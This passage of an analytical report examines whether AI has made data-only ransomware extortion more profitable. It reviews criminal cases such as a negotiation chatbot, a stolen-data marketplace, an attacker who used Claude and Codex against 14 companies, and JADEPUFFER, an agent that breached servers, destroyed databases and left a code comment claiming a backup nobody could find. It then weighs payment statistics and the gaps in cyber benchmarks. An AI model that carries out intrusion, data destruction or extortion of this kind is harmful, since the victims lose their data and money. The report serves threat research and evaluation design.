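A chatbot could handle many ransom negotiations at once, at any hour and in several languages. It might also be harder to sway emotionally. A negotiator at GuidePoint told IT Brew (2025) that his team appeals to criminals' emotions, for instance by presenting the victim as a small firm founded by two brothers. But a chatbot that could grant discounts might concede more than the gang wanted.

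By August 2025, that negotiator had seen messages that felt like an LLM had written them, but he had not encountered the chatbot tactic. Global has since disappeared, according to ISACA. The accounts of its chatbot describe what the group offered its affiliates, but none covers a negotiation the chatbot conducted. They also don't show that the chatbot made victims more likely to pay, although ISACA presents it as a new way to pressure them.

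### Leak Bazaar's terms

In March 2026, a marketplace called Leak Bazaar advertised that it would sort stolen data for sale. Flare reports that its operator, who called himself Snow, offered thieves 70% of each sale and kept 30%. Conti and LockBit usually kept about 20% of a ransom for supplying the software and the leak site. Snow was therefore asking a larger share for sorting and selling data than those groups took for supplying the tools for extortion. But 30% was only his asking price, and 30% of a sale may be far less money than 20% of a ransom.

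Thieves could sell a set of data once, after which Snow would withdraw it, or sell it repeatedly at half price. If an exclusive buyer would pay $100,000, the thief would receive $70,000, compared with $35,000 from each buyer at half price. Two half-price sales would therefore earn the thief as much as one exclusive sale, and three would earn more.

Snow planned to sort the data by customer, with financial results for traders, research for competitors and personal data for other criminals. He also offered to advise on negotiations with victims, using the processed data as leverage. He required at least 100 gigabytes of unpublished data, mostly in English, from companies with revenue above $10 million. The LLM in the Enron tests handled other languages well, so Snow's preference for English suggests that his human analysts or his buyers were less able to work in other languages than the software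 was.

None of this shows that the service worked. When the service launched, Flare researcher Tammy Harper said she was still waiting for its first victim, and neither her analysis nor the news coverage of the launch reports a completed sale. Jamie MacColl of RUSI doubted that a large market would develop unless criminals' existing ways of making money began to fail. Will Lyne, who heads economic and cybercrime work at London's Metropolitan Police, asked in the same news article why criminals would bother while easier money was available.

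Trust is another obstacle. A buyer can test a few stolen passwords, but cannot easily check whether a company's unpublished accounts are complete or whether someone else has bought them too. Snow proposed to run sales through the guarantor of an established criminal forum. That might protect the buyer's money, but the buyer still would not know whether an analyst had understood the accounts.

Some groups already do this work themselves. Flare describes one, called Anubis, that sorts its victims' data and publishes long articles about them in the style of investigative journalism. Flare does not say whether Anubis uses AI for this.

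### Break-ins without known earnings

In other cases, AI clearly helped hackers break in, but there is no sign that they made any money. One hacker used several LLMs to get into nine Mexican government agencies within weeks. Uren writes that the hacking went very well but that the hacker struggled to make money from his access. Uren does not describe what the hacker tried, so it is unclear whether the difficulty was in sorting the data, negotiating or finding a buyer.

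Another case left much better records. The attacker worked from a server he had hacked, and its owner copied the attacker's files before cleaning the machine. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (2026) analyses them. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, partly because he asked Claude to edit a CV with his full name on it. He broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

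This man also used AI after the break-in. Claude ranked the stolen data by dollar value in a report titled "Goldmine", according to the security blog flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster*. OALABS also describes Bitcoin wallet theft and research into access brokers, who trade in ways into hacked networks. He apparently still had to find out who might buy what he had stolen.

Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that the logs contained nothing to confirm that this man had profited. Uren's claim that he also struggled to make money goes slightly further than this evidence, because a sale he arranged over a messaging app on his phone would have left no trace in the logs.

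### JADEPUFFER

The security company Sysdig reported what it believed to be the first ransomware operation that an LLM ran from start to finish. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent broke into one server and used it to attack another, which held a company's production databases. Sysdig could study the agent's commands because they passed through the first server. When a login failed, the agent found and fixed the cause in 31 seconds.

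The agent handled the extortion much less well. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records with a random key, displayed the key once and never saved it or sent it anywhere. The victim could not recover the records and, as far as Clark could see, neither could the attacker. The agent also deleted whole databases. According to a comment in its code, it had first copied the data to another server, but Clark found no evidence of this. WatchGuard's *Ransomware* tracker classes the program as effectively a wiper, a type of malware that permanently destroys data.

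The attacker therefore had no key to sell and perhaps no data to publish, so a victim who understood this would have had no reason to pay.

The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation. The model may have reproduced it from its training data, in which case any payment would have gone to a stranger. Clark could not rule out that the operator had supplied the address, because it also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. That seems less likely, because the operator would have to control one of the best-known example addresses.

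Other analysts doubted that the agent had acted alone. Scholes (2026), in *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*, cites a colleague at the security company Expel who points out that a person still directs the model, and that this operator looks unskilled. An experienced extortionist would have made sure the agent kept the key and checked the payment address. The operator continued anyway, and Sysdig later reported that the same actor had deployed ransomware designed to destroy AI models.

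### More break-ins or more pressure

Experienced groups also use AI to break in. Uren describes FortiBleed, a June 2026 campaign in which attackers used AI to collect login details on a large scale. Analysts have linked the campaign to the ransomware groups INC and Lynx, and the stolen logins were later used for data extortion.

Uren sees groups responding in two ways to fewer victims paying. INC and Lynx attack more organisations, while FulcrumSec tries to get more money from each one. By the earlier revenue formula, a group whose payment rate fell from 20% to 15% could make up the loss with a third more victims or payments a third larger. Adding victims helps only if the group has enough people to deal with them.

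GuidePoint's findings offer some support for the INC and Lynx approach. The company says access to networks is the main short-term influence on how much ransomware groups collect, because a flaw in widely used equipment can give them new victims for months. GuidePoint bases that judgement mostly on groups that encrypt files, whose victims may pay even if nobody has read the files.

Uren's cases do not fit neatly with his conclusion that technically minded criminals use AI to hack while sophisticated ones use it to negotiate. INC and Lynx are experienced, but he describes them using AI to hack. FulcrumSec, his main example of a group that does not need AI to break in, says it used Avnet's OpenAI keys to write scripts for copying data. The inexperienced man in Ethiopia used a model to estimate the value of what he had stolen.

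### Missing experience or visible failure

One explanation for the contrast is that AI does not supply criminal experience. A model can write a demand, but an extortionist also needs a safe way to receive the money, buyers for the stolen data if victims don't pay, and a reason for victims to believe his promises. FulcrumSec had built relationships with journalists and researchers who would publicise its thefts. The JADEPUFFER operator apparently did not check whether he could be paid.

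FulcrumSec's apparent advantage is uncertain. Novo Nordisk and Manchester Airports Group both reportedly refused to pay, and nobody has reported a payment from Avnet. Uren says that FulcrumSec and DragonForce sometimes get paid, and GuidePoint implies the same about FulcrumSec, but neither names a sum or a victim. Refusals are easier to find because criminals publish data from companies that refuse to pay and usually leave out those that pay, so judging FulcrumSec by its public cases would underestimate its success.

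The same problem affects the evidence about newcomers. The man in Ethiopia left his files on someone else's server, and JADEPUFFER ran its commands through a machine that Sysdig could observe. People who make such mistakes are also more likely to bungle an extortion. More careful beginners may be earning money without anyone noticing that they are beginners or that they use AI.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 newcomers use AI to break into companies and 40 of them make money. If researchers discover 10% of the failures but only 1% of the successes, they would find an average of six failures and 0.4 successes, so about 94% of the cases they saw would be failures. If they found three cases, the chance that all three were failures would be about 82%. The Mexican, Ethiopian and JADEPUFFER cases could therefore all look like failures even if AI-assisted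 newcomers often succeed.

Newcomers also failed before they had AI. GuidePoint has classed 139 groups as "emerging" over the years and expects only about one in three to become established. Researchers would have to compare beginners who use AI with beginners who don't to show that AI leaves them without something they need, and nobody has published such a comparison. Anthropic's account of GTG-2002 doesn't provide this evidence because it omits the operator's past experience and earnings.

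FulcrumSec was less than a year old when GuidePoint described its methods, but its members may have had earlier experience with extortion. GuidePoint notes that members of groups that break up tend to reappear in others, so the group's age isn't enough to conclude that it learned to negotiate with AI's help.

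## Payment figures and surveys of criminals' use of AI

Individual cases can't show whether AI has made extortion more profitable, partly because failed extortions come to light more often than successful ones. Figures that cover many victims are better evidence. If AI were helping criminals make more money from stolen data, more victims of data-only theft might pay, or those who pay might pay more. First demands might also be closer to the final payments, and negotiations might be shorter.

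### Payment rates in 2025 and 2026

Coveware, a company that handles extortion cases for victims, publishes the most useful payment rates because it separates data-only cases from the rest. Its *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) reports that about 20% of victims paid in the last quarter of 2025, then a record low. *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), from Coveware's parent company Veeam, reports that the rate rose to 23% in the first quarter of 2026 and fell to a new low of 19% in the second. The rate rose slightly in the third quarter, when nearly 80% of cases still ended without payment, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

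Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* reports that 19% of victims in data-only cases paid in the third quarter of 2025. The rate rose to about 25% in the next quarter and fell to a record low of 15% in the second quarter of 2026, before another small rise. This rate should have gone up if AI had made threats to publish stolen data much more persuasive, but it has shown no lasting rise.

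These rates are based on few cases. Coveware's percentages for victims' industries fit totals of 111 cases in the last quarter of 2025 and 99 in the second quarter of 2026. In the earlier quarter, about a third of cases, or roughly 35, involved no encryption. At a rate of 25%, about nine of those victims would have paid, and at 15% about five, so different decisions by four companies could account for the whole drop.

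The figures for late 2025 also fit poorly with Coveware's view that encryption is the better way to make victims pay. If 25% of victims who only had data stolen paid, and 20% of all victims did, then only about 18% of victims whose systems were encrypted can have paid. But the next quarter's cases support that view. Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) reported that a disproportionate share of payments still went to groups that mainly encrypt.

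Coveware has also estimated payment rates for Cl0p's mass thefts, which involve no encryption. Close to 25% of more than 100 victims paid after the first campaign in 2021, and about 2.5% of 2,000 to 3,000 paid after the MOVEit thefts in 2023. That is still 50 to 75 payers, probably more than in 2021. Coveware recorded no payments after the 2024 campaign.

In late 2025 Cl0p stole sensitive data from users of Oracle's business software, but few victims engaged with the group or paid. Most could not work out what it had taken, which should help an extortionist who knows what is in the files, but better-researched messages are of little use if victims won't engage.

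### Larger payments for stolen data

Fewer of Coveware's clients were paying, but the average payment rose. In the table, the payments for the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 are calculated from the percentage changes Coveware reported. The last column is the payment rate times the mean payment, as in the earlier revenue formula.

| Quarter | Payment rate | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean revenue per victim |
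|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 23% | about $377,000 | about $140,000 | about $87,000 |
| Q4 2025 | about 20% | $592,000 | $325,000 | about $118,000 |
| Q1 2026 | 23% | about $681,000 | about $300,000 | about $157,000 |
| Q2 2026 | 19% | $1,881,000 | $150,000 | about $357,000 |
| Q3 2026 | just over 20% | $1,025,000 | $400,000 | about $210,000 |

Criminals took about three times as much per victim in the second quarter of 2026 as in late 2025, even though the payment rate was at its lowest. Coveware's James Finlay similarly warned in an ASCII.jp interview, *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026), that the total paid to criminals may not have fallen and may even have risen.

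A few very large payments for stolen data caused most of the jump. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) links them to the Silent Ransom Group, which targets prominent law firms. The group's members phone employees posing as IT support, and some have walked into law offices and copied files from the firms' computers.

In October 2026, somebody leaked what appear to be the Silent Ransom Group's chats. *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the group allegedly took $207 million from 27 law firms in six months, an average of about $7.7 million each. *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis linked addresses in the leak to known extortions but could not confirm every claim.

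These payments show that data-only extortion can be very profitable, but not that AI made it so. Law firms are known to hold their clients' secrets, so a group that targets them has done much of its data triage before it steals anything. The phone calls also took a lot of human work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Luna Moth Leaks Shed Light on Ransomware Group's Inner Workings* (2026), which uses another name for the group, describes one person keeping an employee calm on the phone while a second operated the employee's computer.

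Chainalysis also found that the median payment across all ransomware rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026). Chainalysis suggests that criminals who analyse stolen data to make more targeted threats may have contributed to the rise.

But the total paid in ransoms fell from $892 million to $820 million, as @IT's *ランサムウェア「身代金総額は減った」が攻撃は増加、“中小”が狙われている？* (2026) reports, while the number of payments stayed roughly flat. The mean payment must therefore have fallen slightly while the median more than quadrupled. Better pricing would be more likely to raise both. Fewer very small payments and fewer very large ones could produce the same figures without any change in how criminals use data.

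The reported fall in the total could disappear, because Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to approach or pass $900 million as it identifies more criminal addresses.

### Do demands fit victims better?

If criminals were estimating victims' limits more accurately, the gap between the first demand and the final payment should shrink. A Sophos survey suggests the opposite for large companies. Help Net Security's *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (2026) reports that the median demand made of these companies nearly doubled to $2 million and their median payment reached $1.54 million, but the typical share of the first demand that they paid fell for the second year running. One in five paid more than the first demand.

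This is weak evidence against better pricing, because a gang that knows a victim's limit may still deliberately start with a high demand, as Black Basta did. The survey also found that demands and payments fell for mid-sized organisations. Better pricing might raise demands on rich victims and lower them for poorer ones, but a simple rule based on revenue might have the same effect.

A person can also tell an extortionist what a victim will pay, as an outside negotiator once did for Conti. KrebsOnSecurity's *Feds Suspect Ransom Negotiator Ran ShinyHunters Extortion Site* (2026) reports that American investigators have identified executives at two negotiation firms who had unusually close relations with ShinyHunters. From a well-judged demand alone, an analyst could not tell whether the gang had used an AI model, a careful accountant or an informant.

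Negotiation length is harder to check because nobody seems to publish regular figures on it, as Coveware does for payment rates. Shorter negotiations would also be hard to interpret, because a victim may stop talking after a convincing first message persuades them to pay or after deciding never to pay.

### Who is in each sample

Published payment rates for roughly the same period range from below 10% to almost half, mainly because the companies that publish them count different victims. Coveware counts its own clients, and Veeam warns that they are not a representative sample of the market. Coveware's figures leave out victims who ignore a demand or deal with the criminals on their own.

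S-RM, a consultancy that also responds to attacks, found that 24% of ransomware victims paid in 2025, up from 14% in 2024, according to IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* (2026). Coveware's four quarterly rates for 2025 also average 24%, but that was down from about 30% in 2024.

S-RM also reports that 30% of victims with fully working backups still paid. They had little need for a decryption key, so many probably paid because of the stolen data. The figure is some of the best evidence that stolen data gives criminals leverage, but it doesn't show whether the criminals used AI to sort the data.

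Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48% of victims whose data was encrypted paid the ransom, close to the average for the past four years. This rate excludes victims whose data was stolen but not encrypted, and their decisions would be the best evidence of how valuable it is for criminals to read stolen files.

At the other extreme, the news service Ransomnews looked only at victims whose decision had become public. DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026) reports that just under 9% of them paid in the first eight months of 2026. The sample includes no payments to Qilin, but TRM Labs, another blockchain-analysis company, found 108 in the first halves of 2025 and 2026 combined. A company that pays to keep a theft secret has a strong reason to hide the payment too, so public cases miss many of the victims who gave in to an effective threat.

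Chainalysis traces payments to addresses it has linked to criminals, so it misses payments to addresses it has not yet identified. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* reports that the Chainalysis payment rate fell from 62.8% in 2024 to 28% in 2025, while incidents rose by 50% and the number of payments stayed relatively flat. The rise in incidents and flat payments would have cut the rate only to about 42%. Chainalysis may have used different counts to calculate the rate, so the size of the fall is doubtful.

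### Akira, Qilin and the supply of victims

GuidePoint Security used TRM Labs' data to compare two double-extortion groups, Akira and Qilin. Its text gives Akira's average payment for early 2025 as $413,000, but dividing Akira's total by its number of payments gives about $538,000. GuidePoint also gives $413,000 as Qilin's average, which matches Qilin's payment data, so it may have copied that figure to Akira by mistake. The table uses the calculated averages.

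| Group and period | Payments found | Total | Mean payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akira, first half of 2025 | 78 | over $42 million | about $538,000 |
| Akira, first half of 2026 | 39 | $8.7 million | about $223,000 |
| Qilin, first half of 2025 | 65 | $26.8 million | about $412,000 |
| Qilin, first half of 2026 | 43 | $19.9 million | about $463,000 |

GuidePoint attributes Akira's success in 2025 to a flaw in SonicWall devices, which companies use to give staff remote access. Akira collected logins through the flaw in 2024 and kept using them in 2025, even on devices whose owners had installed the fix. GuidePoint has seen no comparable campaign from Akira since, so payments may have fallen because there were fewer victims.

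But that accounts for only part of the lost income. If Akira had received half as many payments of the same average size, it would still have made about $21 million. It made $8.7 million because the average payment also fell by nearly 60%. The SonicWall flaw may have let Akira into richer companies, or later victims may have had better backups, but GuidePoint's figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

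Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that Akira's attacks reached record volumes in July and August 2025, after the half-year in which the group collected the $42 million. Comparing the first halves of two years therefore leaves out whatever those later attacks earned.

Other data support a link between access and income. Chainalysis found that ransomware losses and the number of American companies listed on leak sites rose about 30 days after payments to access brokers jumped.

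Qilin seems to have had plenty of access to victims in the first half of 2026 but more trouble turning it into money than a year earlier. The group named 659 victims on its leak site, up from 326 in the first half of 2025, yet its income fell by about a quarter. For every 100 victims Qilin named, TRM Labs found fewer than seven payments, down from about 20. These are not true payment rates, because groups often leave paying victims off their sites, and TRM Labs may still find more payments from 2026.

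GuidePoint says victims now pay mainly when attackers have destroyed their backups and left them no other way to recover. If so, Qilin lost income because its attacks did too little damage, and reading the stolen files better might not have helped much. Neither group's figures show how much it used AI.

### How many extortionists use AI

No published survey seems to count how many extortion groups use AI, or in what share of their cases. GuidePoint says it has repeatedly seen criminals use language models to analyse stolen data and pressure victims, but doesn't say in how many cases. Before 2026 it had mostly seen them use models for translation and deceiving people. It also cites Google's finding that attackers used models most often for research and troubleshooting. Anthropic's count of what banned users did is closer to a survey by task, but it covers only people one developer caught.

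A survey of incident responders would not establish how often criminals use AI, because responders mostly have to guess from the writing. If a model wrote 10% of extortion messages, and a responder recognised 80% of those but wrongly suspected 20% of the messages that people wrote, the responder would flag 8% of all messages correctly and 18% by mistake, and would report that AI wrote 26%. The responder would also miss a gang that used a model to read the stolen files but wrote its own messages.

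Leaked chats are better evidence because they show members discussing their tools and dividing up the work. The Silent Ransom Group's messages run from August 2025 to September 2026, when capable agents were widely available. The phone operation in the leak relied on people following scripts, though the group could have used a model to write the scripts or read the stolen files. Each leak also covers only one group, and groups with careless members may be more likely to have their chats leaked.

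### Why falling payment rates don't settle it

In the third quarter of 2026, criminals claimed a record number of victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) offers AI as a possible explanation. It cites the research firm Comparitech, which counted 2,627 claimed attacks, 27% more than in the previous quarter. Victims had confirmed 247 of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026) reports that Nord Security counted 2,894, up only 8.6%. Nord's researchers attribute the growth to recovery from police takedowns, rivalry between gangs and the ease of stealing data without encrypting it, but the totals are consistent with either explanation.

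Payment totals are just as poor a test when they fall, because victims have become better at restoring their systems, regulators watch payments more closely, and some governments forbid public bodies to pay. Victims have also learned that payment may not buy silence. ASCII.jp reports that criminals made one victim pay eight times. After the company Klue reportedly paid the Icarus group to delete stolen customer data, a second group turned out to have samples of it.

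The change in a payment rate combines all of these influences:

observed change = change that would have happened without AI + effect of AI

Coveware can measure a fall in the payment rate, but not what the rate would have been without AI. Suppose the rate falls from 25% to 20%. If better defences and greater distrust alone would have cut it to 15%, AI raised it by five percentage points. If they would have cut it to 20%, AI had no effect.

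AI could lower the payment rate while raising a gang's income. Suppose a gang extorts 100 large companies, and 25 of them pay $400,000 each. With AI, it has time to extort 100 small companies as well, and ten of those pay $50,000 each. Its payment rate falls from 25% to 17.5% and its mean payment from $400,000 to $300,000, but its income rises from $10 million to $10.5 million.

A fairer test would compare gangs that adopted AI with similar gangs that did not, over the same months and with similar victims. The gangs that adopted AI might still have been more skilled to begin with, so researchers would also need to know how well each gang had done beforehand.

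FulcrumSec, an obvious group to study, accounted for only 4% of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2026. Coveware seems to have handled about 100 cases per quarter earlier on. If it did so again, FulcrumSec had four victims among them, and one more payment would raise the group's payment rate by 25 percentage points.

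## What capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges and company thresholds measure

Payment figures reflect the effect of AI along with everything else that changed for extortionists. In a controlled test, evaluators can isolate AI's effect by giving the same job to people with and without a model. Universities, governments and AI developers already run many cyber tests on new models. Whether those tests cover extortion depends on what they score and where each task ends.

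### Flags, rewards and known flaws

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions. An agent scores 1 if it produces the flag, a hidden string that proves it has solved the task, and 0 if it doesn't. In one task, the agent gets eight files from a website that protects its login with one-time passwords. It has to find the username and password in one file, find a programming error that lets it skip the one-time password, and log in to collect the flag, which is the only thing on the server that affects its score.

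Cybench also has a guided mode, in which the agent answers a series of questions on the way to the flag and earns a fraction of a point for each. The first question in this task is which file contains the login details. Answering it takes a little data triage, but the agent has only eight files to search, and one of them is certain to hold the answer. An extortionist with hundreds of thousands of files doesn't know whether any of them will frighten the victim.

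The UK government's AI Security Institute has its own suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks and also gives credit only for the flag, as McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues explain in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

Other benchmarks use flaws in real software. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could find, exploit or repair 40 flaws for which organisations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. An exploit generally counted as a success if it worked on the flawed software but failed on a repaired version. In one example, the exploit let a user delete someone else's project.

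BountyBench also converts scores into dollars. The best agent at finding flaws succeeded on 12.5% of the tasks, which corresponded to $3,720 in rewards. Those rewards reflect what a report is worth to the software's owner. A thief's income depends on whose data the flaw exposes and what the victim will pay to keep it private, so a flaw with a small reward could earn a thief a lot of money if a hospital runs the software.

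Anthropic tests its newer models on a much larger set of real flaws. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company's CVE Rediscovery benchmark covers 1,829 published vulnerabilities and Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them. The benchmark measures whether a model can find a flaw, which happens several steps before an attacker steals any data.

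### Ranges that stop at the theft

A cyber range can test a longer attack. The AI Security Institute built one called The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an agent attacks in 32 steps. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the whole attack would take people 20 hours. McFadyen and colleagues say the agent's goal is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. Its score depends on how far it gets through the 32 steps.

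Exfiltration therefore counts in The Last Ones, so the range comes closer to extortion than any CTF task. But the goal already identifies the data worth taking, and an agent earns no credit for understanding what it took. If the range had followed Black Basta's attack on the Brazilian company, it would have covered the two days in which the group took over the network and copied the data, but not the more than three weeks of extortion that followed.

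The Last Ones range is also becoming too easy. In the AI Security Institute's first tests, Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The news site The Decoder reports that a later version finished it in 6 of 10 and that the latest models have saturated the institute's tests. Evaluators can make a range harder by strengthening the network's defences or by adding work after the theft. The institute plans to strengthen the defences, because the range has no active defenders and does not penalise agents for setting off alarms.

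That would be a better test of attacks on well-protected companies, but extortionists such as FulcrumSec mostly rely on their victims' carelessness.

Some tests begin after a break-in, and their creators call them "post-compromise". In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), the simulated networks contain traces of earlier intruders, and success means taking full control of more machines. In *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), Mamun, Gaber and colleagues give an agent access to one machine and score it on a chain of nine or ten tasks. It has to spread through the network, read a protected file and remove its tools. The agent gets credit for reading the file regardless of its contents.

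One task in the longer chain is to find a suspicious archive that belongs to an administrator. This is triage, but the archive is useful because it may help the agent take over more of the network. An extortionist also needs material that will make the victim pay.

Evaluators test how an intruder spreads, finds passwords and copies data after the break-in, but the tests in the table leave out the work that turns stolen data into money.

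| Test | What earns credit | Where the task ends | Triage, pricing or messaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | The flag | Flag found | In guided mode, finding a file with login details |
| BountyBench | Finding, exploiting or repairing a flaw | Exploit or repair works | None |
| CVE Rediscovery | Finding a published flaw | Flaw found | None |
| The Last Ones | Progress through 32 steps | Data copied out of the network | None |
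| *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | Machines under full control | Control of the machines | None |
| *Autonomous Adversary* | Each of nine or ten tasks | File read and tools removed | Finding one archive that may give more access |

Adding extortion to the end of a cyber range isn't enough, as an older test shows. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 3 models attempt a simulated ransomware attack whose last phase covered actions after the break-in. In 85 runs, every attempt to exploit the target failed. Current models are far better at breaking in, but if a model must do so before it can reach the files, a test can't measure how well it would have sorted them when it fails. The Ransomware 3.0 prototype avoided this problem because it started on a machine that the attacker already controlled.

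### What company thresholds cover

Developers use test results to decide how much to restrict a model. Some set thresholds, levels of capability at which they will add safeguards or withhold the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports on the model's pre-release tests. Its summary covers chemical and biological weapons, AI research and alignment under the company's main safety policy. It treats cyber tests separately and concludes that the model shows no sign of being able to develop "novel offensive capabilities".

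Novelty is a poor test of how much a model could help with extortion, because criminals mostly use AI there to do familiar work with fewer people. Even a model that produces no new techniques could let one person do the work of Black Basta's data analyst for many victims at once. Novelty is a sensible test for models that might produce new ways to break in.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 names four of the company's cyber tests in its summary: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. All four concern software flaws and ways to exploit them.

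For AI research, Anthropic checks whether AI has at least doubled the speed of the company's own development work over a sustained period. A similar measure would suit extortion better, such as whether a model lets one person handle twice as many victims.

Developers test some of an extortionist's other skills, but under different risks. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) divides the dangers of AI into seven areas. The lab tests cyber offence with CTF tasks and exploit writing, tests persuasion separately, and puts fraud by groups of AI agents under collusion. It found that none of the models it tested in 2025 crossed its early-warning line for cyber offence, while most crossed the one for persuasion.

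Writing excellent extortion messages would therefore not change a model's cyber rating from the lab. It might raise the persuasion rating, but the lab measures persuasion by how far a conversation changes opinions, and a company may believe a threat and still refuse to pay. Anthropic's influence-campaign test has a similar limit. It scores how well a model plans and runs a covert influence operation, and it appears in the Opus 5.5 card under agent safety, separate from the cyber tests.

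Anthropic and the Shanghai lab are only two developers, and others may set their thresholds differently. But a developer that rates each risk area separately can easily miss a criminal who needs moderate ability in several of them.

### Why a capability score is not a risk estimate

Tests that included extortion would still not show how much harm AI does. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (February 2025), Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that evaluators treat a model's success on a task as evidence of risk, when it is only one part of the risk. A risk assessment normally identifies a danger, then estimates how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A benchmark identifies a danger and helps estimate how often it will occur, because criminals are more likely to use a model that works. It can't show whether they have a reason to use the model or what would happen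 if they did.

The two researchers suggest that criminals might adopt an AI tool because it cuts costs, lets them attack many more victims, requires little skill or helps them get past defences. The damage then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many new attackers it brings in.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda apply this to phishing. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and models can write fluent phishing emails for very little money. Another organisation's count rose gradually until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly. The organisation attributed the drop to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishers, though they accept that criminals may have been slow to adopt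 the tools.

The evidence is thin, because a count of reported attacks is a poor measure of how convincing they were. Still, the argument applies to extortion. Judged by the four reasons for adoption, data triage looks attractive to criminals, since it saves labour, lets them handle more victims and takes little technical skill. But phishing shows that a model can do part of a crime with little effort without making the crime more common. If victims refuse to pay because they have backups or don't trust the criminals, reading stolen files faster may change as little as writing phishing emails faster did.

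Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro as assistants to hackers. They wrote 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask. The models answered 33% to 55% correctly and rarely refused. The researchers judged the risk to be moderate because such answers help people who already understand known techniques use them faster.

They were more worried about automating what ransomware groups do after a break-in, which they expected to be fairly easy and to save a lot of labour. A few months later, GTG-2002 used Claude Code for much of that work. But the prediction was narrower than it sounds, because the example given was Conti's leaked playbook of programs to install and commands to run, which has little to do with reading a victim's accounts.

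Their own questions also leave out most of an extortionist's work. They organised the questions by the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue Anthropic used to count what banned users did. Three of its categories are close to extortion. These are collection (gathering data from a victim's network), exfiltration and impact. Of the 100 questions, 17 involved collection, but the published breakdown has no entry for exfiltration or impact.

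Even the collection category only loosely matches triage. One sample question is about searching a Linux system for access keys, which an intruder would mostly use to get further in. An evaluator could therefore report good coverage of collection without testing whether a model can recognise a damaging contract.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider the objection that evaluators should test widely and treat the results as an early warning, because nobody can predict which abilities will become dangerous. They reply that time and money are limited, so someone has to choose what to test. The objection is still a good argument for testing extortion, because tests that cover only break-ins would give no warning about the rest of the crime.

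### Reasons for leaving extortion out

Evaluators could give several reasons to defend the omission, and they cite some of them in their papers to explain what they chose to test.

One reason to test break-ins first is that an extortionist without access has no data to sort. The same access could also serve a spy or a saboteur, so a test of break-ins covers many crimes. Wan and colleagues also chose their tests partly in response to government concerns, including that AI could help find vulnerabilities and help less skilled attackers. These are good reasons to start with break-ins but weaker reasons to test nothing else, because many criminals get in without AI. The Silent Ransom Group phoned its victims' employees, and other groups buy stolen passwords. A model that sorts files would help these groups even if it couldn't hack.

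Evaluators sometimes skip the break-in. Mamun and colleagues start their test inside the network, and the AI Security Institute's conclusion about Mythos Preview applies to weakly defended companies "where access to a network has been gained". A test that started with the stolen files would skip only a little more of the attack.

A more serious reason is that sorting files is ordinary office work, which models already do. If every model can summarise contracts, a test of this ability won't distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, and no company would withhold a model because it reads contracts well. That reasoning is probably right for release decisions, but police forces, insurers and possible victims also want to know how much labour AI saves extortionists, and they can't learn that just from knowing that models do this work. The laboratory tests described earlier don't establish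 it either, because their error rates varied widely and none covered ransom pricing.

Evaluators also have little ground truth, the set of correct answers against which they mark a model. A program can instantly check a flag, but nobody has a list of the documents that would most frighten a given company. In Redgrave's test of legal review, even the lawyers disagreed about which documents were relevant. Lukošiūtė and Swanda say this kind of difficulty led them to concentrate on techniques whose answers they could check automatically.

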